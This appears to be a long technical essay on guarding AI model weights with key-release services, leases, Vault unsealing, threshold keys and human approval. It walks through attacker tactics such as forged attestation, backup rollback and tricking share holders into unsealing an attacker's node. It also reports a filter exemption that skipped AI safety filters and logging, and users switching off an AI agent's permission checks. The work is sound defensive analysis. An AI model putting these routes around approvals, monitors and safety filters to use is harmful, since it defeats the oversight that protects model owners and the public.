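    end indivisible step

    data_key = unwrap(request.wrapped_key)
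    send encrypt(data_key, request.public_key)
```

The tests before the indivisible step don't depend on earlier releases, so the service can run them for many machines at once. During the indivisible step, no other request can read or change the record. Otherwise two machines could request the key when only one release was left, and both would pass the budget test and get it.

The service saves the record before it sends the key. If it sent the key first and then crashed, that release would not be counted. When the record is saved first, a crash can use up a release without delivering a key. Das describes this dilemma for a similar system: if it is unclear whether a release went through, restoring it could allow it twice, while always counting it could lock out honest users. Key releases have a fairly simple remedy. If a machine repeats a request with the same public key, the service can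 resend the same encrypted reply without counting it again, because only that machine can open it.

Machines renew their one-hour leases by passing the check again, but renewals don't send them the key a second time or count against the budget. Checking the example fleet's 2,548 machines one at a time takes about 49 minutes, so hourly renewals would leave a single verifier little time for new starts. The owner would need at least one more verifier.

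### A 14-day job and 50 extra machines

Suppose the example training job runs for 14 days on 2,048 servers and starts 8 times a day. If every server needs the key at every start, the job needs 2,048 × 8 × 14 = 229,376 key releases. Now suppose an intruder who controls the scheduler adds 50 machines that run the approved software.

If each extra machine requests the key only once, together they use 0.02% of the budget, and nobody is likely to notice. If they restart whenever the job does, they would need 5,600 releases, and the budget runs out at the 110th of the 112 starts. The job then stops nine hours before its planned end, more than 13 days after the intruder's machines got the key.

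A realistic budget would be even less sensitive, because nobody knows in advance how often a job will restart. If failures occur at random, the number of starts has a standard deviation of about 11. A budget that rarely runs out would need to allow about 20 more starts, or about 41,000 spare releases.

A cap on machines reveals the intruder much sooner. The cap of 2,056 covers the job's servers and 8 spares, the same proportion that ByteDance keeps. While the job is running, at most 8 of the 50 extra machines can get the key, and the service immediately refuses the rest. If the spares already hold leases, it refuses all 50.

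After a power fault, the job's servers keep their places until their leases expire, which takes up to an hour. If the fault lasts longer, the intruder's machines might request the key first. The service would then refuse the key to at least 42 of the job's own servers or spares. The job could not start unless somebody removed the extra machines, so engineers would soon look for the reason.

| Limit | Value | Effect of 50 extra machines |
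|---|---|---|
| Total releases, with a new key at every start | 229,376 | None if they start once, or a stop 9 hours early if they restart with the job |
| Total releases, if servers keep their keys | About 2,160 | The budget runs out after about 8 days |
| Machines at once | 2,056 | The service refuses at least 42 requests immediately |

A budget works better when servers keep their keys through restarts, as in the second row. The job then needs 2,048 releases for the first start and about 112 for replacements, and the extra machines use up nearly half of the replacement releases.

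To apply a cap, the service must tell machines apart, for example by the individual identities that Schambach and colleagues give to virtual machines. The cap also limits leases, not copies of the key. An intruder could shut down a genuine server, wait for its lease to end, and give its place to another machine. The number of leases would look normal, and that one machine could be enough to steal the weights if the intruder can also read its memory or forge its attestation.

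### Keeping the count right

Companies usually run several copies of a key service so that one failure doesn't stop the cluster. If three copies each counted admitted machines separately, together they could admit 6,168 machines under a cap of 2,056.

Das suggests dividing the allowance into separate parts so that no two copies can use the same release. This works fairly well for a release budget but badly for a machine cap. If one of three copies failed, its share of the cap would be unavailable, and only about 1,370 of the 2,048 servers could start. For a cap, the copies should share one record and change it only when a majority of them confirm the change. Das avoids a single shared counter because the draft concerns detailed model outputs, which a busy service may release far more often than keys. The example fleet requests a key every 4.7 seconds on average, which an ordinary shared database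 can easily handle.

An attacker who can't edit the record may still be able to replace it with an older copy. In an example from Das, a customer is allowed 100 detailed responses and has used them all. An attacker then restores a copy of the software saved when the count was 20. If the real count is kept in protected storage outside that copy, the count is still 100 and the service refuses the next request.

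For the training job, restoring a four-day-old backup would bring back 65,536 releases. It would also empty the list of machines, because every lease in the backup would have expired. Up to 2,056 new machines could then get the key while the genuine servers were still using it. The genuine servers' renewals would start to fail within the hour, too late to prevent the releases.

A hardware counter that can only go up prevents this. The service does not have to update the counter at every release, and Das allows for batches. For instance, the service could reserve 2,048 releases at a time, which would take 112 updates over the whole job. After a crash, it would lose the rest of the current batch, less than 1% of the budget.

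If owners have to restore an old backup after a real failure, the service should treat every existing approval as cancelled and request new ones. It also needs a clock that the cluster's administrators can't change, since setting the clock back by a week would extend every lease by a week.

### Renewing a lease at 3 a.m.

A 14-day lease that begins at 3 a.m. also ends at 3 a.m., when the approvers are probably asleep. The company can avoid this by setting leases to end on weekday afternoons and requesting renewals three days early. The new lease can start when the old one ends, so renewing early loses no lease time.

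Shorter leases limit how long a thief can exploit a false approval, but they require more votes. With three approvers, the 14-day job needs 6 votes if leases last a week, 42 if they last a day and 168 if they last six hours. Since a thief may need only one release, leases shorter than a day seem to add more work than protection.

A grace period can cover a missed renewal. Under Sirraya Labs' *Lease Cap*, a specification for permissions that need regular renewal, a holder in the grace period does not lose service immediately but must contact the issuer again before getting access. For the training job, a 12-hour grace period could allow replacements for failed servers but no additional machines.

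If nobody renews the approval in time, the company must either stop the job or let it run without new key releases. Stopping it for an eight-hour night would waste about 131,000 GPU-hours. Letting it run may not help for long, because the job fails every three hours on average. If its servers need a new key at each start, the first failure stops it anyway. If they keep their keys and the 8 spares already have theirs, the job could last about a day.

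Stopping a job when its lease ends improves security only on machines whose software carries out the stop. Approved software can erase the key and the weights at that point, so somebody who breaks in later finds neither. A machine that a thief already controls would keep both. If a training job misses a renewal and nobody suspects an intrusion, it therefore seems better to refuse new key releases, alert the approvers and let the job continue. If the approvers end the lease because they suspect an intrusion, the job should stop. It can write a last checkpoint first, because that doesn't need a key release.

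### What revocation leaves in place

Revoking an approval stops new key releases under it. It does not erase a data key that a server has already received, or the decrypted weights in the server's memory.

*How unusable KMS keys affect data keys*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, illustrates this with an encrypted disk. The server's hardware keeps the disk's data key for as long as the disk is attached. If the owner disables the wrapping key, the server and disk keep working until the server needs that key again, for example to reattach the disk. Even new requests to use the wrapping key may succeed briefly, since AWS says that disabling a key takes a little time to reach its whole system.

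Developers can build software that stops when it loses its key. According to Camunda's *Key state behavior*, when a customer disables the external key for the company's hosted workflow service, the running cluster becomes inaccessible and may freeze. An inference server could likewise shut down when its lease ends, but only if it is running the approved software.

In addition to revocation, the owner should therefore respond to a suspected theft by shutting down the affected machines, encrypting the stored weights again with a new data key, and deleting the files that the old key opens, including backups. These steps don't affect files the thief has already copied. Deleting the wrapping key in a hurry can cut the owner off from everything that depends on it. AWS advises disabling a key first and setting an alarm to find out whether anything still uses it.

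### Separate keys for jobs and sites

An approval exposes less when it covers a key that can decrypt only a limited set of data. Giving each job its own wrapping key takes almost no extra work, since the owner just encrypts the same 32-byte data key once per job. The owner can then disable one job's wrapping key without stopping the others. But every job still receives the same data key, so a thief who gets it from one job can decrypt every copy of the files.

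Giving each job its own data key requires encrypting a separate copy of the model for that job. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes, so 200 small jobs a day would mean writing 400 terabytes daily. If all the copies contain the same model, separate keys also give little protection, since a thief needs only one copy and its key.

Separate data keys are much more useful for training checkpoints, because the weights change throughout the job. If every checkpoint has a new data key, a key stolen in the first week opens only one early checkpoint. A thief who wants the finished model must steal another key later, by which time the approval may have ended or somebody may have noticed the first theft.

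Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for websites, considered using separate keys to restrict its customers' keys to particular data centres. A different key for each data centre would have multiplied the storage by the number of data centres, so Cloudflare looked at using two key pairs, one of them shared by all its data centres in the EU. An AI developer has far fewer keys to store. Twenty models at 10 sites would need 200 wrapped data keys, which fit in a small file.

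### How people lend their keys in Red October

Cloudflare's *Red October* (2013) describes a decryption server that people can authorise in advance, for a limited time and number of uses. Cloudflare built it so that no employee could decrypt sensitive data alone.

Each user has a private key, which the server stores in encrypted form and can decrypt only with the user's password. When someone encrypts a file, the server makes a separate encrypted copy of the file's data key for every pair of authorised users. Five users form 10 pairs, so the server makes 10 copies of the key, and decrypting any copy requires the private keys of both users in that pair. Cloudflare considered Shamir's method of splitting a key but preferred this simpler approach, which uses standard encryption functions.

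A user gives approval by entering a password and choosing a time limit and a number of uses. The server then unlocks the user's private key and keeps it in memory. Once two authorised users have given approval, other systems, including Cloudflare's build system, can have files decrypted with nobody present.

In an example from the project's manual, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, three users each lend their keys with limits of 2 hours and 34 minutes and three uses. The reference page for the code that stores these permissions, pkg.go.dev's *keycache* (2024), also lists limits on who may use a permission and which file labels it covers. The manual gives conflicting accounts of whether the server checks the labels when it decrypts, so a company should test that limit before relying on it.

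Granting access takes two people, but one administrator can delete all current permissions with a single command. A riskier feature saves permissions to disk and can later restore them over the current ones. Restoring them requires passwords from several users, but an outdated copy could bring back uses that the server had already counted.

For the example training job, two approvers could lend their keys for 14 days and 229,376 uses. Until they do, the encryption itself prevents one person from opening the file. Once they do, the server holds both private keys, and the time limit and remaining uses are only numbers in its memory, so somebody who takes over the server can ignore both limits. Red October checks the requester's password but not what software the requester is running, so for model weights it would also need an attestation check.

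### Keeping the key service offline

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose connecting the key service only when it is needed, which they call "controlled availability". This gives an attacker fewer opportunities to request a decryption at an unexpected time. They also recommend logging every use of the service to decrypt weights, whether or not the service stays online.

How much this helps depends on how often machines start. If the company connects the service for ten minutes at each of the training job's 8 daily starts, the service is offline for 94% of the day. Ten verifiers could check all 2,048 servers in about four minutes, so ten minutes should be enough. But one of the 500 inference replicas starts every 43 seconds on average, so a service that supports them would hardly ever be offline. The method therefore suits training jobs and models that the company rarely loads.

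Hourly lease renewals would also keep the service online. The company could assign the renewals to a separate system that records leases but has no access to the wrapping keys.

An attacker who already has a program inside the cluster can wait for the next connection, so the key service still has to apply all the tests in the release check. If the company uses software to make the connection automatically, it could have that software verify the job's signed approval first. The software should run on a different system from the scheduler, or an intruder who controls the scheduler could connect the key service at will.

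## How is the key service itself protected and restarted?

A key service that releases keys automatically can unlock every model at any hour, so an attacker who can read its memory does not need to deceive an approver. The service normally keeps its wrapping keys in encrypted storage, so after each restart either people or another machine must supply a separate key before the service can unlock anything.

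### Starting Vault by hand

Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, can work either way. It can serve as a key service because it can hold wrapping keys and use them to unwrap data keys. According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, Vault starts in a "sealed" state, in which it can reach its stored data but can't decrypt it. Until somebody unseals it, users can't sign in, and almost nothing else works.

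Vault uses three layers of keys. An encryption key protects the data, a root key protects the encryption key, and an unseal key protects the root key. By default, Vault splits the unseal key into shares with Shamir's method. The holders enter their shares one at a time, in any order, and can use different computers. Once they have entered enough shares, Vault reconstructs the unseal key and decrypts the root key, which then stays in memory.

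A node (one running copy of Vault) stays unsealed until it restarts, somebody seals it, or its storage fails beyond repair. Share holders must unseal each node separately, so if a power fault restarts three nodes with a threshold of three shares, they need to make nine entries, although the same three people can make all of them. If only one node fails, an unsealed standby can take over, and the share holders don't have to unseal the failed node immediately.

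A single operator with root (full administrator) privileges can seal a node. Vault then discards the root key from memory, and only a quorum can unseal the node. This lets one person stop all new key releases on discovering an intrusion. A malicious operator could use the same command to cause an outage, but not to get a key.

Manual unsealing is practical because a key service restarts far less often than the servers that depend on it. Suppose a power fault stops the whole example fleet, including its key service, once a month. If unsealing needs three of five people, the average wait is the same 7.8 minutes as for an approval, and the training job loses 0.02% of its monthly capacity. If the fault comes at the start of an eight-hour night when nobody answers, the job loses 1.1%. The company therefore needs a few key-share holders spread across several time zones.

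Vault needs the key shares only to start. Once it is running, it answers requests according to its rules, and an intruder who can read the node's memory can take the root key without any shares.

### The team that put its keys in a script

Some teams keep the quorum but automate it, so that no people take part. Hsiao (2018), in *Pros and cons for automated vault unseal*, asked Vault's discussion group why operators so often seemed to work around the quorum. Jeff Mitchell, replying for HashiCorp, recalled a company that required every application to run in an auto-scaling group, which starts and removes machines automatically. Because new Vault nodes start sealed, the team worried that the group would gradually replace all its unsealed nodes with sealed ones without anyone noticing.

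Mitchell recalled that the team wrote a script to unseal new nodes and hardcoded the keys in it. Vault still required the full number of shares at every start, but anyone who could read the script had them all. Mitchell said this "basically defeated the security model entirely" and thought the company should have exempted Vault from its policy.

Mitchell did not think such workarounds were common, since operators who follow the normal procedure have no reason to post about it. Most of the exceptions, Mitchell said, were small companies worried about availability. In a company of 10 people with a threshold of three, three of the 10 must be available whenever Vault restarts. The explanation is plausible, but Mitchell was defending HashiCorp's own product and gave no figures.

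For larger teams, Mitchell described a common arrangement with 15 shares and a threshold of three, so that about five holders are available at any hour. In the example fleet, this would keep the average wait at 7.8 minutes day and night. It would also give a thief 455 possible groups of three to recruit, compared with 10 when there are five holders.

### What people lose with automatic unsealing

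HashiCorp's alternative to the script is Auto Unseal, which it recommends for most users. When a node starts, it sends the encrypted root key to a cloud key service or a hardware security module (HSM), which decrypts it, so nobody needs to be present. People receive recovery keys instead of unseal keys, again split into shares with a threshold.

| Action | Who can do it with manual unsealing | Who can do it with automatic unsealing |
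|---|---|---|
| Start a node after a restart | A quorum of share holders | The node itself, if the cloud service accepts it |
| Seal a node | One root operator | One root operator |
| Reopen a node that somebody has sealed | A quorum of share holders | A quorum of recovery-key holders, or anyone who can restart the node |
| Create a root token, a credential with full rights | A quorum of share holders | A quorum of recovery-key holders |
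| Start a node while the cloud service is down | A quorum of share holders | Nobody |
| Restore a backup after losing the cloud key | A quorum of share holders | Nobody |

The biggest drawback of automatic unsealing is that people can no longer refuse to unseal Vault. With manual unsealing, an attacker who copies Vault's encrypted storage to another machine can't open it without the share holders. Automatic unsealing lets the attacker open it with only the node's permission to use the cloud key, and the people who hold recovery keys may never find out.

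Automatic unsealing also makes it harder for people to keep Vault sealed. A sealed node reopens when it restarts or when a quorum of recovery-key holders unseals it, so an intruder who can restart the machine can undo an emergency seal within moments. To make the seal last, the operator must also revoke the node's permission to use the cloud key, which is easy to forget during an intrusion.

Recovery keys cannot decrypt the root key, so if the cloud service is unavailable, the people who hold them can't start Vault, even if every holder is present. If someone permanently deletes the cloud key, the company can't recover the Vault cluster, even from backups. The documentation of OpenBao, an open-source program derived from Vault, gives the same warning.

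HashiCorp describes recovery keys as purely an authorization mechanism, so only software enforces this quorum. Somebody who can alter the program could skip the check. Altering the program would not bypass manual unsealing, at least while the node is sealed, because the machine does not contain the key needed to unseal it.

Whoever controls the cloud key's policy gains the powers that people lose. Mitchell advised companies to let only the machines that run Vault use the key, and to set alerts for any change, but acknowledged that a sufficiently senior cloud operator could override the restriction. A single cloud administrator may therefore be able to open an otherwise carefully guarded key service.

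HashiCorp's paid Enterprise edition can reduce the risk of a lockout by accepting two or three automatic unsealing services and starting when only one is available. HashiCorp advises choosing services that are unlikely to fail together, such as keys from two cloud providers. But each added service gives a thief another way in. If each has an independent 2% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one of three is compromised is 5.9%. Companies also can't add human share holders as a fallback, because this feature doesn't allow manual and automatic unsealing together.

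Vault does not offer a compromise in which a running node would check a new node's attestation and then pass it the root key. People would need to bring their shares only when every node was down. A forged attestation could then expose the root key, so the nodes should accept only processors on an approved list.

### Splitting the key among servers

Another way to avoid relying on a single cloud service is to split the key among several servers that each check the requesting machine. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design for a service whose AI outputs outsiders can verify by rerunning the model. In that design, the split key protects users' prompts and the model's answers, but the same method could protect a wrapping key for model weights.

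Separate servers hold n shares of the private key, and any t shares are enough to rebuild it. A verifier that needs to read a disputed answer starts approved software in a trusted execution environment and sends its attestation report to the servers. Each server checks the report, opens an encrypted connection and sends its share. The verifier rebuilds the private key in protected memory, decrypts the answer, runs the model again and erases the key.

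A dishonest server can give its share to a machine that failed the check, but a thief still needs t − 1 more shares. The servers also refuse requests for keys that the operators have retired, which limits what a thief can decrypt later.

The weak point for model weights is that every accepted verifier combines the shares into the whole private key. One machine with forged evidence could keep that key and decrypt everything users encrypted under it. In a service for model weights, the servers should instead use threshold cryptography to unwrap one data key jointly. A machine with forged evidence would then get only that data key, although this may be all a thief wants if the target is a single valuable model.

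Alves and colleagues assume that trusted execution environments work as intended. The defences they list against a compromised environment include hardware attestation and code measurement, but an attacker fakes both in the attacks on Intel and AMD processors. Requiring more shares doesn't help, because every server accepts the same false report.

Google used a two-party version in its Privacy Sandbox, a set of advertising tools for Chrome and Android. Two coordinators each held part of a private key, so neither could decrypt the advertising data alone. According to Google's *Coordinator Purpose In Aggregation Service*, browsers and phones encrypted reports with a public key, and only a program in a trusted execution environment could obtain the private key. The coordinators also kept a ledger to stop advertising companies from processing the same reports repeatedly, and a job failed if the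 company had used up its allowance. The key service's operators therefore enforced a budget, though it limited the processing of reports instead of key releases.

Google announced on October 17, 2025 that it would retire most of the advertising tools, including both kinds of report that the aggregation service decrypted (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*). It blamed low adoption and doubts about the tools' value, and did not mention any failure of the split keys. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) dates the tools' removal to version 150 of Chrome in July 2026.

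### What one shared weakness does to a quorum

Suppose that a company splits its wrapping key among five servers and any three can use it. Each server has a 2% chance of compromise in a given year, and the five chances are independent. The chance that an attacker compromises at least three is:

10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ ≈ 0.008%

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three servers from five, and the other terms cover four or all five falling. The resulting probability is about 1 in 13,000, roughly 260 times lower than for a single server.

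Adding a 0.5% chance of one event that exposes all five servers, such as a flaw in their common software or the theft of an administrator's account, raises the total to 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000078, or about 0.51%. That is about 65 times the previous total, and nearly all of it comes from the shared event.

| Arrangement | Independent failures only | With a 0.5% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 2% | 2.5% |
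| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.51% |
| All 5 of 5 | 0.0000003% | 0.50% |
| Any 3 of 15 | 0.3% | 0.80% |

These risk percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the shared risk is much larger than the chance of several separate failures. Requiring all five servers instead of three hardly improves security, and it stops every release when one server is offline. Reducing the shared risk from 0.5% to 0.1% helps far more, because it cuts the total risk with three of five servers to 0.11%.

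Two servers with little in common can be safer than five similar ones. If both must take part and the shared risk is 0.1%, the total risk is 0.14%. But requiring both makes the service less available. If each server is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, a service that needs both is unavailable for about 174 hours a year, compared with about five minutes for one that needs any three of five.

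Failures with a shared cause also make that five-minute estimate too optimistic. In June 2025, Google Cloud suffered a large outage after a policy change with blank fields reached its Service Control program. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's explanation that the program read the faulty record in each region and then crashed repeatedly. The outage did not expose secrets, but five key servers that read the same faulty policy could all crash at once.

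### How to make the servers independent

Five servers can be in different cities and still depend on the same password. The following table lists what the servers are likely to share and how a company could separate each shared dependency.

| Shared item | Effect of one failure | Way to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators or sign-in system | One stolen account can control a quorum | Different staff and separate sign-in systems |
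| Software | One bug or malicious update can reach every server | Different programs, or updates on different days after separate checks |
| Processor design | One hardware flaw can expose every share | Processors from different manufacturers |
| Release policy | One edit changes every server's decision | A separate copy on each server, with its own approval |
| Hosting company | One company's staff can reach every machine | Several companies |
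| Key generation and backups | One complete copy makes the shares irrelevant | Joint generation of the shares and separate backups |

If any three of five shares are enough, no administrator, company or program should control more than two. This requires at least three hosting companies, because with only two, one would have at least three of the five servers. With three, two companies can host two servers each and the third can host one. The service then keeps working if any one company goes offline.

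Using separate administrators and hosting companies seems the best first step because it requires no new software. Writing several different programs for the same job is expensive, and programmers who follow the same specification may make the same mistake. Staggered updates are a cheaper partial remedy. If the company updates two servers on Monday and the others on Thursday, a malicious update reaches only two servers at first, and the company has three days to notice it.

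### Whether five servers can replace five people

In some ways, servers protect a key against theft better than people do. They answer within seconds at any hour and apply the same checks to every request, however many they receive. An attacker can't bribe a server, but could bribe its administrators.

The five servers are not equivalent to a human quorum, because they all apply the same rule to the same evidence. If an intruder in the scheduler starts 50 extra replicas of approved software, every server contributes its share. Using separate companies and processors does not prevent this, because every server is working correctly. A forged attestation report also works against all five. If an attacker has a 1% chance of producing one in a given year, the risk to the example key rises from 0.51% to about 1.5%, whatever the quorum.

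A human approver could ask who ordered the extra replicas, but people also share weaknesses. Five approvers may report to the same manager or believe the same false message, and a 0.5% chance of either would raise their risk just as it did for the servers.

The company can give each server the approvers' public keys, so that it checks the job's signed approval as well as the machine's attestation before contributing a share. An attacker who forged an attestation report would still need a valid approval. This only works if no administrator can replace the public keys on enough servers to form a quorum.

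### Restarting when everything has stopped

After a total outage, the key service may need something that can't start without the key service. For example, if share holders must sign in before they can unseal Vault, and the sign-in system keeps its password in Vault, neither can start. The list of share holders' phone numbers may be on an internal website whose disk is also encrypted.

In the talk *Have You Tried Turning It off and Turning It on Again?*, Google engineer Reilly (2017) warned that such cycles can make whole groups of systems impossible to restart. Reilly gave the example of a documentation server, whose recovery instructions have to be stored somewhere else.

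For the example fleet, a workable order might be:

1. Engineers restore power and networking, and check that the clocks are right.
2. Share holders unseal one node of the key service, using printed instructions and credentials that don't depend on the fleet.
3. The verifiers start and load the latest approved policy from a signed copy.
4. The 2,048 training servers and 500 replicas request their keys.

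Each step in a full restart must use only what earlier steps have started. The company can find violations of this rule by restarting a small copy of the whole system from nothing. Reading the design is less reliable, because engineers add dependencies over the years without thinking about a full restart.

*Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues), a chapter of a book by Google engineers, advises against emergency credentials that rely on the usual sign-in services. It also points out a conflict with short leases. A credential that lasts a few hours is safer against theft, but it expires during a day-long outage, when nobody can renew it. Emergency credentials must outlast the longest outage the company expects, so the company has to guard them more carefully than ordinary ones.

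The share holders should also arrange in advance a way to reach each other that works when the company's chat service and network are down. Google places self-contained versions of critical services in equipment racks in different regions, so engineers can start with whichever racks they can reach and work outwards.

A company that uses automatic unsealing also depends on the cloud service. It can't switch to manual unsealing after that service fails, because Vault needs both methods to be available during the switch. Companies that want people to be able to restart the key service without the cloud service must arrange this beforehand.

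### The smart cards in Google's safes

Much can go wrong even when the cards are safe and the holders are willing, as a password-manager outage at Google showed. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how, on September 27, 2012, Google's transport team told thousands of employees that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed. The employees went to look it up in an internal password manager that engineers had built years earlier for a small group of administrators. The main copy stopped responding under the load, and the backup copy then failed in the same way.

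The engineer on call had never dealt with a failure of this service, which had run for five years without an outage. Restarting it required a smart card for an HSM. Google kept such cards in safes at several offices, but not in New York, where the engineer was. A colleague in Australia went to fetch one, but the combination to the safe was stored in the password manager they were trying to restart.

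Someone in California had memorised the combination to another safe and took out a card, but the service still would not start. The engineers in Australia then spent an hour opening their safe with a power drill, but their cards produced the same error. They needed another hour to discover that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. The service restarted when they turned the card over.

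A yearly rehearsal probably would have shortened the outage, because it would have exposed both the circular dependency and the confusing card reader while the service was still working. Google had kept spare cards on different continents, which is good protection against fire or theft, but more cards would not have made the outage shorter.

Rehearsals also reveal lost or damaged shares. Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance a year of losing their share without noticing, and recovery needs three shares. If nobody checks for five years, the chance that fewer than three shares still work is 8%. If the company tests every share once a year and issues a new set when any is missing, the chance of losing the key over those five years is about 0.6%.

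HSM operators have also reported such losses. In the conference talk *Care and Feeding of HSMs*, Pelis (2025), a security engineer at the camera company Verkada, described a typing mistake that led to a quorum lockout and erased all the keys. In another case, someone had overwritten a smart card months before anyone needed it.

### An emergency override that does not become a back door

Sometimes the key service runs but refuses every machine, for example because engineers approved a faulty policy. An override lets people restore service when the normal procedure can't, but it is also what an attacker would most like to find. Joyner and colleagues warn against special accounts that bypass revocation, such as those that give senior employees direct access, because a thief who takes over one can defeat all the other controls.

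The safest override restores the key service and leaves its checks in place. After a faulty policy change, a quorum of share holders could load the last policy that worked, and machines would still have to pass attestation. An override that sends data keys directly to an engineer would be faster to build, but it would leave a key that can decrypt the model on the engineer's laptop.

Engineers under pressure may also want to switch off whichever check is failing. Joyner and colleagues discuss this temptation when certificates expire, and prefer certificates without an expiry date to skipping the validity check. Similarly, an attestation verifier might be unable to download the latest list of revoked processors. It could accept yesterday's list for another day, which carries some risk, whereas turning off attestation would release keys to any machine that requested them.

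If the HSM that protects the wrapping keys breaks, people need a way to replace it. Entrust's *Access Control* describes a set of N smart cards for its HSMs, any K of which can authorize recovery and replacement. The company using the HSM distributes the cards among people in different roles. If Vault relies on such an HSM to unseal automatically, the cardholders can help restore Vault's ability to unseal, which holders of its recovery keys can't do. The cards are useless without a backup of the HSM's encrypted keys, so the company should store that backup where an accident that destroys the HSM won't also destroy it.

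People are bad at procedures they rarely use. Joyner and colleagues found that staff under stress can make emergency tools useless, and recommend keeping emergency procedures as close as possible to ordinary ones. An advantage of manual unsealing is that the share holders practise the recovery procedure each time the company updates its key service, which might be once a month.

An attacker can also cause an outage to get the share holders to enter their shares. The holders would receive an urgent message at 3 a.m. with the address of a node to unseal, and that node could be the attacker's. If three holders entered their shares there, the attacker would have the unseal key. Each holder should therefore use a tool that, like Turnkey's, checks the node's attestation before sending a share, and should get the node's address from the printed instructions instead of the message.

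## When does human approval become a formality?

Nominal approval is an approval step that people carry out but that could not realistically stop a bad key release. Three questions can identify it:

1. Could the approver have recognised a bad request?
2. Could the approver have refused it in practice?
3. Would a refusal have stopped the release?

If the answer to any of them is no, the approval is nominal, however many people signed.

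### How approvals fail these tests

An approver can't recognise a bad request that looks the same as a good one. Suppose Ben receives this:

> Approve image 9f2c… for training job 31?

Ben can check that the hash matches the one in the release notes, but the hash reveals nothing about what the software does. A job name such as "eval-rerun-4" is no better, since whoever files the request chooses the name. Ben could judge a request like this one:

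> Ana wants to replace the image for training job 31. The new image changes 214 lines in four files, none of them in the program that loads the weights. Two separate builds produced the same hash. The job's 2,048 servers and end date stay the same.

Ben can read a 214-line description in a morning, and a change to the loading program would stand out. A separate tool should generate the description from the files, because a thief who wrote it would leave out the important line.

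Even an approver who notices something odd may be unable to refuse. With 18,384 requests a day, nobody has time to investigate one. Even if there are only a few requests, approvers are under pressure not to leave the cluster idle, because the example training job wastes 16,384 GPU-hours for every hour it waits. They have to justify that loss the same day if they refuse an honest request, but they may never find out if they approve a theft.

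The company can make it easier for an approver to refuse by letting the job restart on the last approved image while somebody investigates. If that image contains the bug that stopped the job, restarting on it won't help, and the approver needs a manager who will accept the delay.

Refusing a request achieves nothing if the requester can get the key another way, such as by editing the release policy or using a machine that can unseal the key service automatically. Standing exceptions also create ways around approval, and companies forget about them. According to ai.rud.is, a setting at Anthropic let the traffic of outside workers who give feedback on its models bypass the filters that block dangerous biology content. The exemption lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. The setting also turned off logging of what the filters would have flagged, so none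 of it reached a reviewer. An exception in a key service could stay hidden just as long if it skipped both the approval and the log.

### What reviewers catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how carefully people read these prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

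Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system proposes, may explain part of this result. The decline during the session looks more like fatigue.

The result applies fairly well to a system that asks people to approve every key release, because that system would also produce a long series of nearly identical prompts. Approvers who guard real weights would probably take more care than testers with nothing of their own at stake. But the testers could see the danger in the text of the command, and a bad key request may show no sign of danger. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the study to promote an automatic reviewer.

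In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People seem to think harder about an occasional decision they can understand, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Engineers who have to approve key releases all day would be tempted to automate their approvals, like the team that put its Vault keys in a script.

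Some evidence on two-person rules comes from hospitals, where a missed error can kill someone. The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues, who found that nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

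*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second check of medication "performative at best". The nurses were short of time and staff, and they knew the patients and the medicines; one said the dose had been right on Wednesday and was still right.

In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted mistakes, 55% of participants noticed an incorrect drug and 60% noticed that the patient's wristband did not match the record. The median participant completed one of the seven items in the double-check.

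Key approvers also see mostly honest requests and sign after a colleague. Their task is harder in one respect, because they may have to understand unfamiliar code, while a nurse can compare a syringe with a written order in seconds. But a company can give an approver who makes three decisions a week much more time than a nurse has on a busy ward.

AI developers do not seem to publish how often a second person refuses access to weights. The closest figures come from British finance. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) summarises a study by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of the boards that approve changes to firms' computer systems. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed in 2019, and some had not rejected any.

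The boards had reason to be careful because major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*, the FCA thought the boards might be acting more as "flight control" than as a check on quality. That is, they may have coordinated the changes without judging them. A more favourable explanation is that engineers dropped weak proposals before a board saw them.

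### When two reviewers are no better than one

Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of bad requests. If two people review independently and both must approve, 9% of bad requests get through (0.3 × 0.3). If the second reviewer always follows the first, 30% get through, the same as with one reviewer. If the second reviewer works independently 1% of the time, as in the hospital observations, 29.8% get through.

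Reviewers may catch fewer than 70% of bad requests. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, two independent reviewers would together miss 75%. It would take nine to do better than a single reviewer who catches 70%.

The table assumes 70% again. All reviewers work independently except in the third row.

| Arrangement | Bad requests that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% |
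| Two reviewers, and both must approve | 9% |
| Two reviewers, and the second follows the first | 30% |
| Three approvals needed, and one refusal rejects the request | 2.7% |
| Any three of five, with refusals ignored | 16% |
| Any three of ten, with refusals ignored | 62% |

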